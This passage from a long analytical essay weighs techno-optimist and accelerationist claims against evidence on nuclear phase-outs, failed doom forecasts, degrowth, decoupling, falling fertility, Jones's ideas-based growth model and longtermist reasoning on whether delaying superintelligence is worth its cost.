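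These numbers come from a working paper. Jarvis and the same colleagues later lowered the estimated cost to €3 billion to €8 billion a year in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), with deaths from air pollution still making up most of it. The economists still think that the closures did more harm than good, and that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to conclude otherwise. The campaign group WePlanet gives a total of 24,000 premature deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). Over fifteen years that would be about 1,600 a year, well above the working paper's figure, and I would treat it with caution.

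Germany's coal generation stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while its renewable capacity more than doubled. The extra deaths came from coal that Germany could have stopped burning if it had kept the reactors. That may help explain why the phase-out stayed popular, with 81% of residents in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that people remember the fear after Chernobyl, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to any particular power plant.

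In Japan the harm came through electricity prices, which rose after the Fukushima accident when all the country's nuclear stations stopped operating and fossil fuels replaced them. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity as a result, and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident had. The journal version (2021) has a more neutral title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*.

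The comparison with the accident depends on how one counts its victims. Hardly any died of radiation, and most died because of the evacuation. The official count of deaths linked to the disaster's aftermath in Fukushima Prefecture has since passed 2,300. In a way this supports Andreessen's argument, because the evacuation was itself a precaution, and for some frail hospital patients it was more dangerous than staying put.

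Both studies support the claim that badly judged caution kills people, but they give much less support to the claim that it stops civilization from growing. Germany generated about 40 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2017 than in 2010, and exported far more, while the average wholesale price fell from $70.70 to $41.80 per megawatt-hour. Jarvis and colleagues think prices would have been lower still without the closures, but the economy grew despite this harmful mistake. Precaution also doesn't explain all of nuclear power's troubles. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as construction costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected.

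### Failed forecasts of famine and collapse

Techno-optimists also point to failed predictions of disaster, usually those of the biologist Paul Ehrlich. *The Population Bomb* (1968) announced that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, far fewer than he predicted. He was especially pessimistic about India, where new varieties helped raise the wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

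In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, another of Andreessen's patron saints, bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Over the next ten years the world's population grew by more than 800 million, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was right in general but somewhat lucky in his dates. When the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time.

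Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a trend and ignore how people respond to it. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, while scientists were still arguing over details. The ozone layer is now recovering, and people did not have to give up refrigerators.

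*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is more careful than Ehrlich's work, although critics often treat the two as making the same mistake. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, so that a change in one affected the others.

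In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, industry grows until it has used up the richest ores. Mining then takes a growing share of investment, leaving too little to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farms run short of fertilizer and machinery, and eventually the death rate rises. When the modellers doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Only runs in which people deliberately levelled off both population and industrial capital avoided a collapse before 2100.

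Economists objected that the model had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less, look for more or find a substitute. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that steady, modest improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control could put off the collapse indefinitely. The original model had mostly included one-off improvements, which exponential growth eventually outstrips.

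Later comparisons with data have supported the book more than its reputation would suggest. The physicist Graham Turner compared it with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, then at the consultancy KPMG, compared four scenarios with newer data. The best fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline. The scenarios barely differ up to about 2020, so a good fit so far is weak evidence of a future collapse. Data from the 2030s and 2040s will provide a much better test.

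### What degrowth would shrink

Degrowth's advocates deny that they want people to have worse lives. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, and Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist, set out a programme with six colleagues in *Nature* in 2022. They want rich countries to cut back the production of fossil fuels, mass-produced meat and dairy, fast fashion, advertising, cars and air travel. Manufacturers would have to make products that last longer. Health care, education, public transport and renewable energy would expand, and people would work shorter hours, with a guaranteed job for anyone who wanted one. Poor countries would keep growing. The group expects total output in rich countries to fall, but regards this as a side effect.

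Degrowth advocates start their case from the state of the planet. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine "planetary boundaries", including ones for climate, biodiversity and fresh water. Each marks the point where the risk of large and perhaps irreversible damage begins to rise. Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in September 2025 that humanity had crossed seven of the nine. The boundaries are cautious judgements, and crossing one does not mean that collapse has begun. Hickel and his co-authors estimate that high-income countries account for 74% of the world's excess use of materials since 1970, which is why they ask those countries to do the shrinking.

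They also argue that rich countries could shrink their economies without much loss. Costa Ricans live slightly longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income, after adjusting for prices. Hickel and Dylan Sullivan calculated in 2024 that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take only about 30% of the energy and materials the world uses now. An accelerationist can reply that Costa Rica did not invent most of the medicines and machines its hospitals use, and that an economy providing only the minimum might produce few new ones. This is probably the best objection to degrowth on its own terms, because its advocates say more about which industries should shrink than about who would pay for discovery.

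The research behind the programme is also uneven. In 2024, Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and judged that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis.

### Can GDP grow while emissions and material use fall?

Degrowth would be unnecessary if economies could grow and do less damage at the same time. Economists call this decoupling. It is relative if damage grows more slowly than gross domestic product (GDP), and absolute if damage falls while GDP rises. The arithmetic is simple:

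emissions = GDP × emissions per unit of GDP

Suppose the world needs to cut emissions by 7% a year. If GDP grows by 2% a year, emissions per unit of GDP have to fall by 8.8% a year. With no growth the required fall is 7%, and if GDP shrinks by 2% a year it is still 5.1%. In recent decades, emissions per unit of GDP have fallen by less than 2% a year. Shrinking the economy would help, but even a degrowth government would need clean technology to spread more than twice as fast as it has so far.

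Absolute decoupling of carbon emissions does happen. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80%. France cut its emissions by more than a quarter between 1979 and 1988, largely by building nuclear reactors. The French case supports the manifesto better than Andreessen's own example, which is that American emissions per head are lower than they were a century ago. The American population has tripled since then, and warming depends on total emissions.

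The argument is now mostly about how quickly countries can cut emissions while their economies grow. Jefim Vogel and Hickel found in 2023 that 11 of 36 high-income countries had achieved this absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, even after counting the emissions behind imported goods. At the rates those countries achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. That figure is damning if the rates stay the same, but it is weaker evidence of what could happen if governments adopted stronger policies, or if solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper.

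The evidence on materials favours degrowth more clearly. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. GDP grew faster, so there has been relative decoupling, but there is no sign of an absolute fall in material use worldwide. Hickel and Kallis concluded in 2020 that there was no evidence that such a fall was possible while the economy kept growing. But tonnage is a crude measure of harm, because it counts a tonne of sand the same as a tonne of mercury. A world that replaced coal with concrete dams might use more material and do less damage.

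### Whether "suicide" is the right word

A programme can fairly be called "suicide" if it would end civilization or permanently stop its growth, and sustainability in the usual sense would do neither. The Brundtland commission, whose 1987 report popularized the term "sustainable development", expected world industrial output to grow five- to tenfold.

Degrowth comes closer, since many of its advocates want rich economies to settle at a lower level of energy and material use and stay there. That would be a kind of stagnation, but nothing in the programme would stop a later generation from voting to grow again. Knowledge could also keep growing. *The Limits to Growth* quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that a constant population and stock of capital need not halt human improvement. It is uncertain whether this would hold in practice, because research costs money and governments find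 it easier to fund when the economy is growing. Degrowth might therefore slow discovery, but that is far from making recovery impossible.

The strong precautionary principle could freeze technology if every government applied it to everything, but none does. A more realistic worry is that restrictions stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, and nuclear power may be an example. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and countries that stop building reactors lose the engineers who know how to build them. But shutdowns are not always permanent. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015 and has since brought back more than a dozen.

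It is less clear whether the nuclear lesson applies to AI. Germany's mistake was to accept a steady, measurable harm to avoid a rare accident that would have done limited damage. Even Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, was endurable for humanity in Bostrom's terms. Engineers could also use thousands of reactor-years of experience to estimate how often accidents happen. In the worst case, AI kills everyone, and there is no record from which to estimate how likely that is.

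One can still compare the stakes, even counting only people alive today. About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths once it arrived. A year's delay then costs f × 62 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves Δp × 8.2 billion lives on average, so it is worth it if

Δp > f × 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0076 × f

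If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300. This rough calculation treats all deaths alike, although many of the people AI saved would be old, and it assumes that a delay lowers the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a delay would only let a more reckless developer take the lead, can accept the calculation and still oppose the delay. But they can't call every delay murder without first estimating how much it would lower the risk (Δp).

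Some defenders of precaution make the same distinction. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that the principle should apply only to dangers that could spread without limit and ruin everything, and they largely exempted nuclear power on those grounds. By that reasoning, much of AI would be exempt too. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and a faulty self-driving car can be recalled, so a rule that kept safe ones off the road would resemble Germany's nuclear closures. The nuclear lesson is weakest for the AI development that the manifesto praises most, an "intelligence takeoff" that people might be unable to reverse.

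## Population collapse as a greater threat than AI

The first of Andreessen's three sources of growth is more people, but in most countries women have too few children to replace their own generation. The population of those countries will eventually fall unless birth rates recover or migrants arrive. For people who fear stagnation, this threat is harder to counter than degrowth because it isn't a policy that someone planned and a government could repeal. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has called population collapse a bigger risk than AI.

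### What Musk has said, and when

Musk has warned about birth rates since at least July 2017, when he responded to a magazine article on low fertility by tweeting that the world's population was "accelerating towards collapse" (Berenson, 2017). In July 2021 he called population collapse potentially the greatest risk to civilization. *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies* (Hou, 2021) reports that he made a weaker claim that December, calling it "one of the biggest risks".

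Musk compared population collapse directly with AI in a June 2022 tweet, writing, "It's a bigger risk than AI, so I'd put it at #1." He added that humanity would cease to exist if the trends continued (Republic World, *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries*, 2022). In another tweet that August, he compared population collapse only with global warming, calling low birth rates "a much bigger risk to civilization" (Fortune, 2022).

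By October 2024 he had put AI first, at least for the near term. He told a conference in Riyadh that AI was "probably the most significant near-term threat" and that population collapse came "longer term than that". He also gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". The National's *There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad* (2024) took him to mean that population was the greater worry in the long run, but in the remarks it quotes he said only that the danger was further off.

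He gave the same odds to The Economist in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years*. When the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, he said yes, according to 赵's Chinese account of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈：AI可能灭绝人类*. He has also kept warning about birth rates, writing in September that "humanity is dying out". Fakti.bg's *Elon Musk warns of risk of extinction of humanity* calls AI the "second" major threat, but that ranking is the outlet's own, and Musk does not seem to have placed birth rates above AI since 2022.

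Some of Musk's figures exaggerate the decline. He said in Riyadh that many countries could shrink to 5% of their present size or less within three generations. That would require each generation to be about 37% as large as the one before (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), which means fewer than 0.8 children per woman. South Korea is one of very few places that have been close to that level. In October 2026, replying to a post about Italy and Japan, he said that "entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever". Women in both countries had about 1.14 children on average in 2025, and at that rate the third generation from now would be 84% smaller than today's. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026) reports that Italy's population nonetheless stayed fairly stable in 2025, because immigrants made up for much of the gap between deaths and births.

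Musk's worries about AI and population collapse are also hard to reconcile. He told The Economist that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years, and that humans would no longer be in charge in ten. The world's population will almost certainly still be growing then. If he is right about AI, a shortage of workers won't end growth, because machines will be doing the work. Low birth rates could still leave the world with few or no humans, but this would be a catastrophe only to someone who values humans for more than their contribution to growth.

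### Andreessen's 50 billion, and others who compare the two

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls Earth dramatically underpopulated and says the population could quite easily grow to 50 billion or more, and then far beyond that once people settle other planets. He expects a population that size to produce scientists and artists "beyond our wildest dreams." He also says the world's population may already be shrinking, but it is still growing by roughly 70 million a year.

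The world's population would have to grow about sixfold to go from 8.2 billion to 50 billion. If women had three children each, roughly the world average in the early 1990s, each generation would be about 1.43 times as large as the last, and reaching 50 billion would take five generations, or 150 years. Better technology might feed and house that many people, but the manifesto doesn't explain why they would be born. In most of the countries with the most technology, women have fewer than two children on average.

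Hardly anyone besides Musk has ranked population decline against AI, though a few economists discuss them together. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania ended a lecture by saying "only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning". Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, quotes him as calling everything else noise. Fernández-Villaverde did not say which of the two was more important. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that innovation will nearly stop for centuries as the population falls, unless machines that can do most human work arrive first. Hanson sees AI mainly as a possible escape from population decline rather than a rival danger.

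### How far and how fast

Demographers measure births by the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. Without migration, a population with low death rates needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size, and the world as a whole needs a little more. The rate needed is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

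The world's fertility rate fell from 2.6 in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in an August 2026 paper that humanity is probably below replacement for the first time in its history. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories and found that 219 had their own downward trend. The recent fall has been steepest in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women, a pattern they say none of the usual explanations fits. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

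A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories at or below replacement and expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now, according to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* In its latest projections, the United Nations (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and fall only to 10.2 billion by 2100.

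The UN's population forecast may be too high. Wood Mackenzie notes that China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 forecast. In the UN's own low-birth-rate scenario, the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). But even these lower forecasts have more people alive in 2050 than today. In *Elon Musk Is An Idiot*, a Bulwark writer who has himself published a book on falling fertility objected to Musk's phrase "population collapse" because, he argued, no collapse is happening.

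The large numbers come later. Suppose the population peaks at 10 billion, every woman from then on has 1.5 children on average, and a generation lasts 30 years. Each generation is then 1.5 / 2.1, or about 71%, as large as the one before. Once the age structure has settled down, the population after t years is

P(t) = 10 billion × (1.5 / 2.1)^(t / 30)

After 60 years 5.1 billion people would be left, and after 120 years 2.6 billion. The population would reach 1 billion in just over 200 years and then fall tenfold every two centuries, so about 1,200 years after the peak only 10,000 people would remain. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar calculation with 1.35 children per woman and reaches 10,000 people in about the year 3000. It proposes that we see no alien civilizations perhaps because they all chose to have too few children.

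*After the Spike* (2025), by the University of Texas at Austin economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, is named for the shape of a graph of world population over many thousands of years. The line is nearly flat until a few centuries ago, rises steeply to about 10 billion, and then, if fertility stays below two children per woman, falls about as steeply. Spears and Geruso point out that annual births already peaked in 2012. They don't think depopulation will solve climate change, because emissions have to fall within decades and the population will not shrink much by then.

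They want the world's population to stabilize rather than shrink indefinitely, partly because other people's discoveries benefit everyone and partly because they think it is good when more people get to live good lives. They also oppose forcing or pressuring women to have children. They say nobody yet knows how to bring birth rates back to two children per woman and keep them there, so they want people to start working on it well before the population peaks. They are much calmer than Musk, although their position rests on the same arithmetic.

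### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population would be a problem for growth even if everyone left were comfortable. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explained why in "The End of Economic Growth?" (2022). In his model, growth in living standards comes from ideas, and ideas come from people. Unlike a single plough, a better plough design can help every farmer at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas rather than the number per person.

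In the simplest version, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge A each year. If there are N researchers, knowledge grows at the rate

(dA / dt) / A = αN

where α is how much one researcher contributes. With a constant number of researchers, knowledge grows at a constant rate forever. If the number instead falls at a rate η, growth starts at some rate g and shrinks at the same pace, so after t years it is g × e^(−ηt). Adding up all the growth from now to the end of time gives g / η, which is a finite number. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling:

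A_final = A_now × e^(g / η)

If knowledge grows by 1% a year now and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the ratio of the two rates (g / η) is 1, and knowledge can never exceed e (about 2.7) times today's level.

| Years from now | Researchers left | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.61% | 1.48 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37% | 1.88 |
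| 200 | 14% | 0.14% | 2.37 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 2.70 |

The 1% decline is close to what low fertility would produce, since a population with 1.5 children per woman shrinks by about 1.1% a year. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. He calls the opposite outcome, in which population and knowledge both keep growing, the Expanding Cosmos.

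The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Jones allows for this with a second parameter, β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, and the ceiling becomes

A_final = A_now × (1 + βg / η)^(1 / β)

Jones and three colleagues had estimated that β is about 3 for the American economy. With that value and the same 1% rates, knowledge stops growing at only 1.6 times today's level. Both versions also assume that people never lose any knowledge. That is optimistic, because a world of 10,000 people could hardly keep a chip factory running, let alone all the trades that supply it.

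The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that fewer people means fewer researchers. The world has about nine million full-time researchers, roughly one person in 900. If the population fell by nine-tenths, raising that share to one in 90 would keep the number of researchers the same. The share has room to rise, since many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research today. But raising it can only delay the fall in researchers, because it can't go above 100%. At 1.5 children per woman, each tenfold increase in the share offsets about 200 years of population decline.

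Some demographers and economists expect low fertility to help the economy. In *Experts*, a post for the campaign group Population Connection, Nater (2026) cites the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner. They could be right about the next few decades without contradicting Jones. Parents with fewer children can spend more on educating each of them, and those children may become better researchers. But better education doesn't remove the ceiling if each generation keeps getting smaller.

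### Whether the decline would last

A decline that takes 1,200 years leaves a long time for fertility to recover, and it has risen sharply before. American women were having about 2.2 children in the mid-1930s and more than 3.6 two decades later. In Kazakhstan the rate dropped to about 1.8 at the end of the 1990s and is now around three. The recovery would not have to come soon, since a population that started growing again at 1 billion would be as large as humanity was in about 1800 and would have far better medicine.

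*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped back below 1.5. Part of the rise came from women having children they had postponed. Spears and Geruso avoid this timing effect by looking at lifetime births. They count 26 countries with good records where the average fell below 1.9, and it has not returned to replacement in any of them.

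Jones also calculated how many children a society should have, taking into account the ideas those children would produce. He found that a society that waits too long to act on this could end up on the path to an empty planet, even if it then makes the best choices available.

None of this shows that fertility will stay low for a thousand years. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of permanently bringing fertility back to replacement. The fall from 10 billion people to 10,000 takes about 41 generations, and the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%, which is within the range Musk gives for AI. If the chance per generation is 10%, the result is about 1%. The generations probably aren't independent, and nobody knows the true figure, but on this model low birth rates are as likely to end humanity as Musk thinks AI is only if recovery is very unlikely in each generation.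 People would also have centuries to respond to the decline, whereas an AI that killed everyone might leave no time to correct anything.

### Who would inherit a shrinking world

Some religious groups still have large families. The Amish of North America number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, there would be about a billion of them in 225 years. By then, the rest of humanity, at 1.5 children per woman, would have fallen from 10 billion to about 800 million. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have more than six children on average. Over enough generations, groups like these could end the population decline by themselves, as Hanson expects.

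For this to happen, their children have to stay in the group and keep having large families. Most Amish children do stay, but a billion Amish could not live as 400,000 do now, in farming communities surrounded by a modern economy that makes their medicines and buys their furniture. Large families were once normal almost everywhere, and most of the groups that had them no longer do. Still, only a few exceptions would be needed to prevent extinction, so this is a strong objection to the claim that low birth rates will end humanity.

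It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants technological growth. The communities that best retain their children as members often do so by limiting their contact with modern education and technology, so a world they inherited might have a large population but very few physicists.

### When machines do the research

In Jones's model, AI researchers can contribute to knowledge just as humans do. If N is the number of humans and M is the number of AI researchers, counted by how many humans each could replace, knowledge grows at a rate of α(N + M). As long as M rises by as much as N falls, knowledge keeps growing by 1% a year, even after the last human has died. Low birth rates then become a reason to build AI rather than to fear stagnation. Wood Mackenzie likewise expects shrinking workforces to give companies more incentive to invest in automation.

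This reverses Musk's comparison, but it gives little reason to hurry. In the worked example, ten years without AI researchers would lower the growth rate of knowledge from 1% a year to about 0.9%, and the world's human population has not begun to shrink. The argument also depends on AI being able to do all of the research. If some necessary step still requires a human, the number of humans available for that step will limit how fast the research can progress.

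Some people worry about depopulation because they want there to be people, and AI that kept knowledge growing would not replace the children who were never born. AI that went wrong could also depopulate the world far more suddenly than any fall in births. Given the odds Musk puts on that, anyone who fears an empty planet has reason to be cautious about AI. Only those who, like Verdon, would be satisfied with machines carrying on the growth can treat AI researchers as a complete replacement for human ones.

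### A small, stable population

Suppose fertility recovers when 1 billion people are left, and the population stays at that level. This would not be a catastrophe if the word means human extinction. It would not be permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense either, unless it stopped humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. In Jones's simplest case, with a tenth as many researchers, knowledge would grow by 0.1% a year and double about every 700 years, without a ceiling. If ideas get harder to find, growth keeps slowing. With β at 3, knowledge would take 10,000 years to reach three times today's level, compared with 1,000 years with ten times as many researchers. The delay might be a catastrophe if a disaster struck before people had learned how to prevent it.

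E/acc measures a civilization by the energy it captures, and by that measure the number of humans hardly matters. One billion people with enough machines could capture more energy than 10 billion without them, and Verdon's formula for total intelligence has no term for people. Energy use can also fall while the population grows. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that world primary energy consumption will peak in 2035 and then decline, while the UN expects the population to keep growing for half a century after that. Without AI, a small population would probably climb the Kardashev scale so slowly that e/acc's founders would call it stagnation.

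Andreessen would have to count a stable world of 1 billion people as a failure, even with AI, because he wants 50 billion. Spears and Geruso would get part of what they want, a stable population, but would still regret the good lives that nobody got to live. Musk's warning of October 2026 was about countries and cultures, and a world of 1 billion could be stable, prosperous and inventive but have no native speakers of Italian or Japanese left.

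## The longtermist view: stagnation is one way to lose the future, and extinction is a surer one

A world that stayed at one billion people forever would also trouble longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of them come from effective altruism, the movement that e/acc's founders mock. Two of effective altruism's co-founders, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, wrote longtermism's best-known books. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on stagnation. Both philosophers hope that civilization will grow and spread into space, but they care more about whether it does than about how soon, for a reason that Bostrom worked out in 2003.

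### What there is to lose

In a passage that Truthdig quotes, MacAskill writes that a civilization "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". An e/acc founder could agree, but MacAskill's claim applies only if future people are sufficiently well-off. If their lives were so bad that they would rather not have been born, the same reasoning would make a civilization twice as large twice as bad. The Kardashev scale has no such condition because it counts every watt the same, whatever it is used for.

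Longtermists do not want to keep things as they are, either. Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Bostrom thinks permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Neither man fits Verdon's occasional description of his opponents as people attached to the present human form.

MacAskill worries about stagnation largely because it could increase "the risks of extinction and permanent collapse". He says a stalled civilization may spend centuries with dangerous technology and without good defences against it. Suppose such a civilization has a 10% chance each century of starting to grow again. It would recover after about 1,000 years on average, which is a millionth of a future that lasts a billion years. But if it also has a 1% chance each century of dying out, its chance of dying out before it recovers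 is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. In this example, nearly all the damage from stagnation comes from the longer exposure to extinction risk rather than from the delay in growth.

Extinction is the surer way to lose the future because it is permanent. A stagnant world loses its future only if it stays stagnant, and every later generation has a chance to change course.

### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from a cost that any accelerationist would recognize. Stars are already burning, and nobody is using most of their energy. To estimate what this costs in lives, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each star, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore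 support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeated the estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second, about a hundred times as many people as have ever lived.

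This looks like an overwhelming case for hurrying, and Bostrom says so before explaining why it is the wrong conclusion. If the future could last T years, a delay of d years loses a fraction d / T of it. Extinction loses all of it, so lowering the chance of extinction by Δp saves a fraction Δp on average. The two are equal when

d = T × Δp

With T at one billion years and Δp at one percentage point, d is 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. People can cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so by this calculation almost any effect on the chance of survival matters more. He concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should minimize existential risk first and treat speed as a much lower priority.

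According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use the phrase from Bostrom's title now usually mean the loss from never spreading through space, whereas he meant the loss from doing it late.

Bostrom notes that the calculation also works for people who value things other than pleasure, such as friendship, good character or self-expression, provided that more of what they value is better and that it counts the same whenever it exists.

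### The same calculation for someone who values only growth

Captured energy also meets those two conditions. Suppose someone cares only about the total energy that civilization captures over the next billion years, and suppose that human extinction would end the capturing. A fifty-year pause in AI development then reduces the total by at most about one part in 20 million. If the pause lowers the chance of extinction by more than that and does no other damage, this person should support it.

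The cosmic ambitions of e/acc make its hurry harder to justify, because people who care about human lives today have much more reason to be impatient. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile for them only if it lowered the risk by at least about one chance in 1,300, whereas one chance in a billion is enough for someone who values only energy over a billion years.

The founders accept part of the premise. In writing that Truthdig quotes, they call the loss of consciousness in the universe "the absolute worst outcome" and acknowledge that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish conscious life in our corner of the universe.

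Their best reply is that a pause might never end. If it has a probability q of becoming permanent, it is worth having only when

Δp > q + d / T

The last term is negligible, so the choice depends on the risks of extinction and permanent stagnation, either of which would lose everything. A pause that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but has a 2% chance of lasting forever would make things worse, for a longtermist as much as for Verdon. Delay also gives other disasters time to happen. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this in a model of an AI laboratory, weighing the danger still ahead against the danger of delay. The 10-million-year figure therefore means that the lost years themselves hardly matter, not that longtermists should support every pause.

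### Discounting, near-zero risk and AI successors

Someone who values the near future more than the far future can avoid this result. If a benefit loses 1% of its value for each year of waiting, a year's delay costs about 1% of everything to come, and a percentage point of risk is worth a delay of one year instead of 10 million. Economists routinely discount, though many philosophers think it is wrong to give a person's suffering less weight because of when it happens. Discounting also fits e/acc badly. If reaching the power of a whole galaxy took Kardashev's 5,800 years, then at a discount rate of 2% a year that power would be worth far less than a single watt today.

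Others think there is no risk worth reducing. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. To reject the fifty-year pause on these grounds alone, he would have to believe that it could not lower the risk by even one chance in 20 million, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence about machines that nobody has built. A stronger argument is that a pause would raise the risk, for instance by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. If that is right, speed and safety do not conflict, and he and Bostrom can want the same policy.

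A third reply is that human extinction would not end growth, because AI systems would carry it on. Verdon has said that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole", which is compatible with this reply. But the reply makes little difference without near certainty that it is right. Suppose he is 99% sure that any AI capable of killing everyone would go on to capture the energy of the stars. The other 1% includes cases in which people use AI to make a plague, or a machine wipes out humanity and then breaks down. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then still justify a delay of 100,000 years, vastly longer than any pause under discussion.

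### What delay costs people now alive

The longtermist conclusion is much easier to avoid for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. On this position, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills people, and the trillions who would never be born lose nothing. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. People now alive who had a chance of surviving long enough to share in the cosmic future would have a strong reason to want the technology soon. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, he also granted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that this perspective favours speed.

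Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works the idea out in detail. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

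(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

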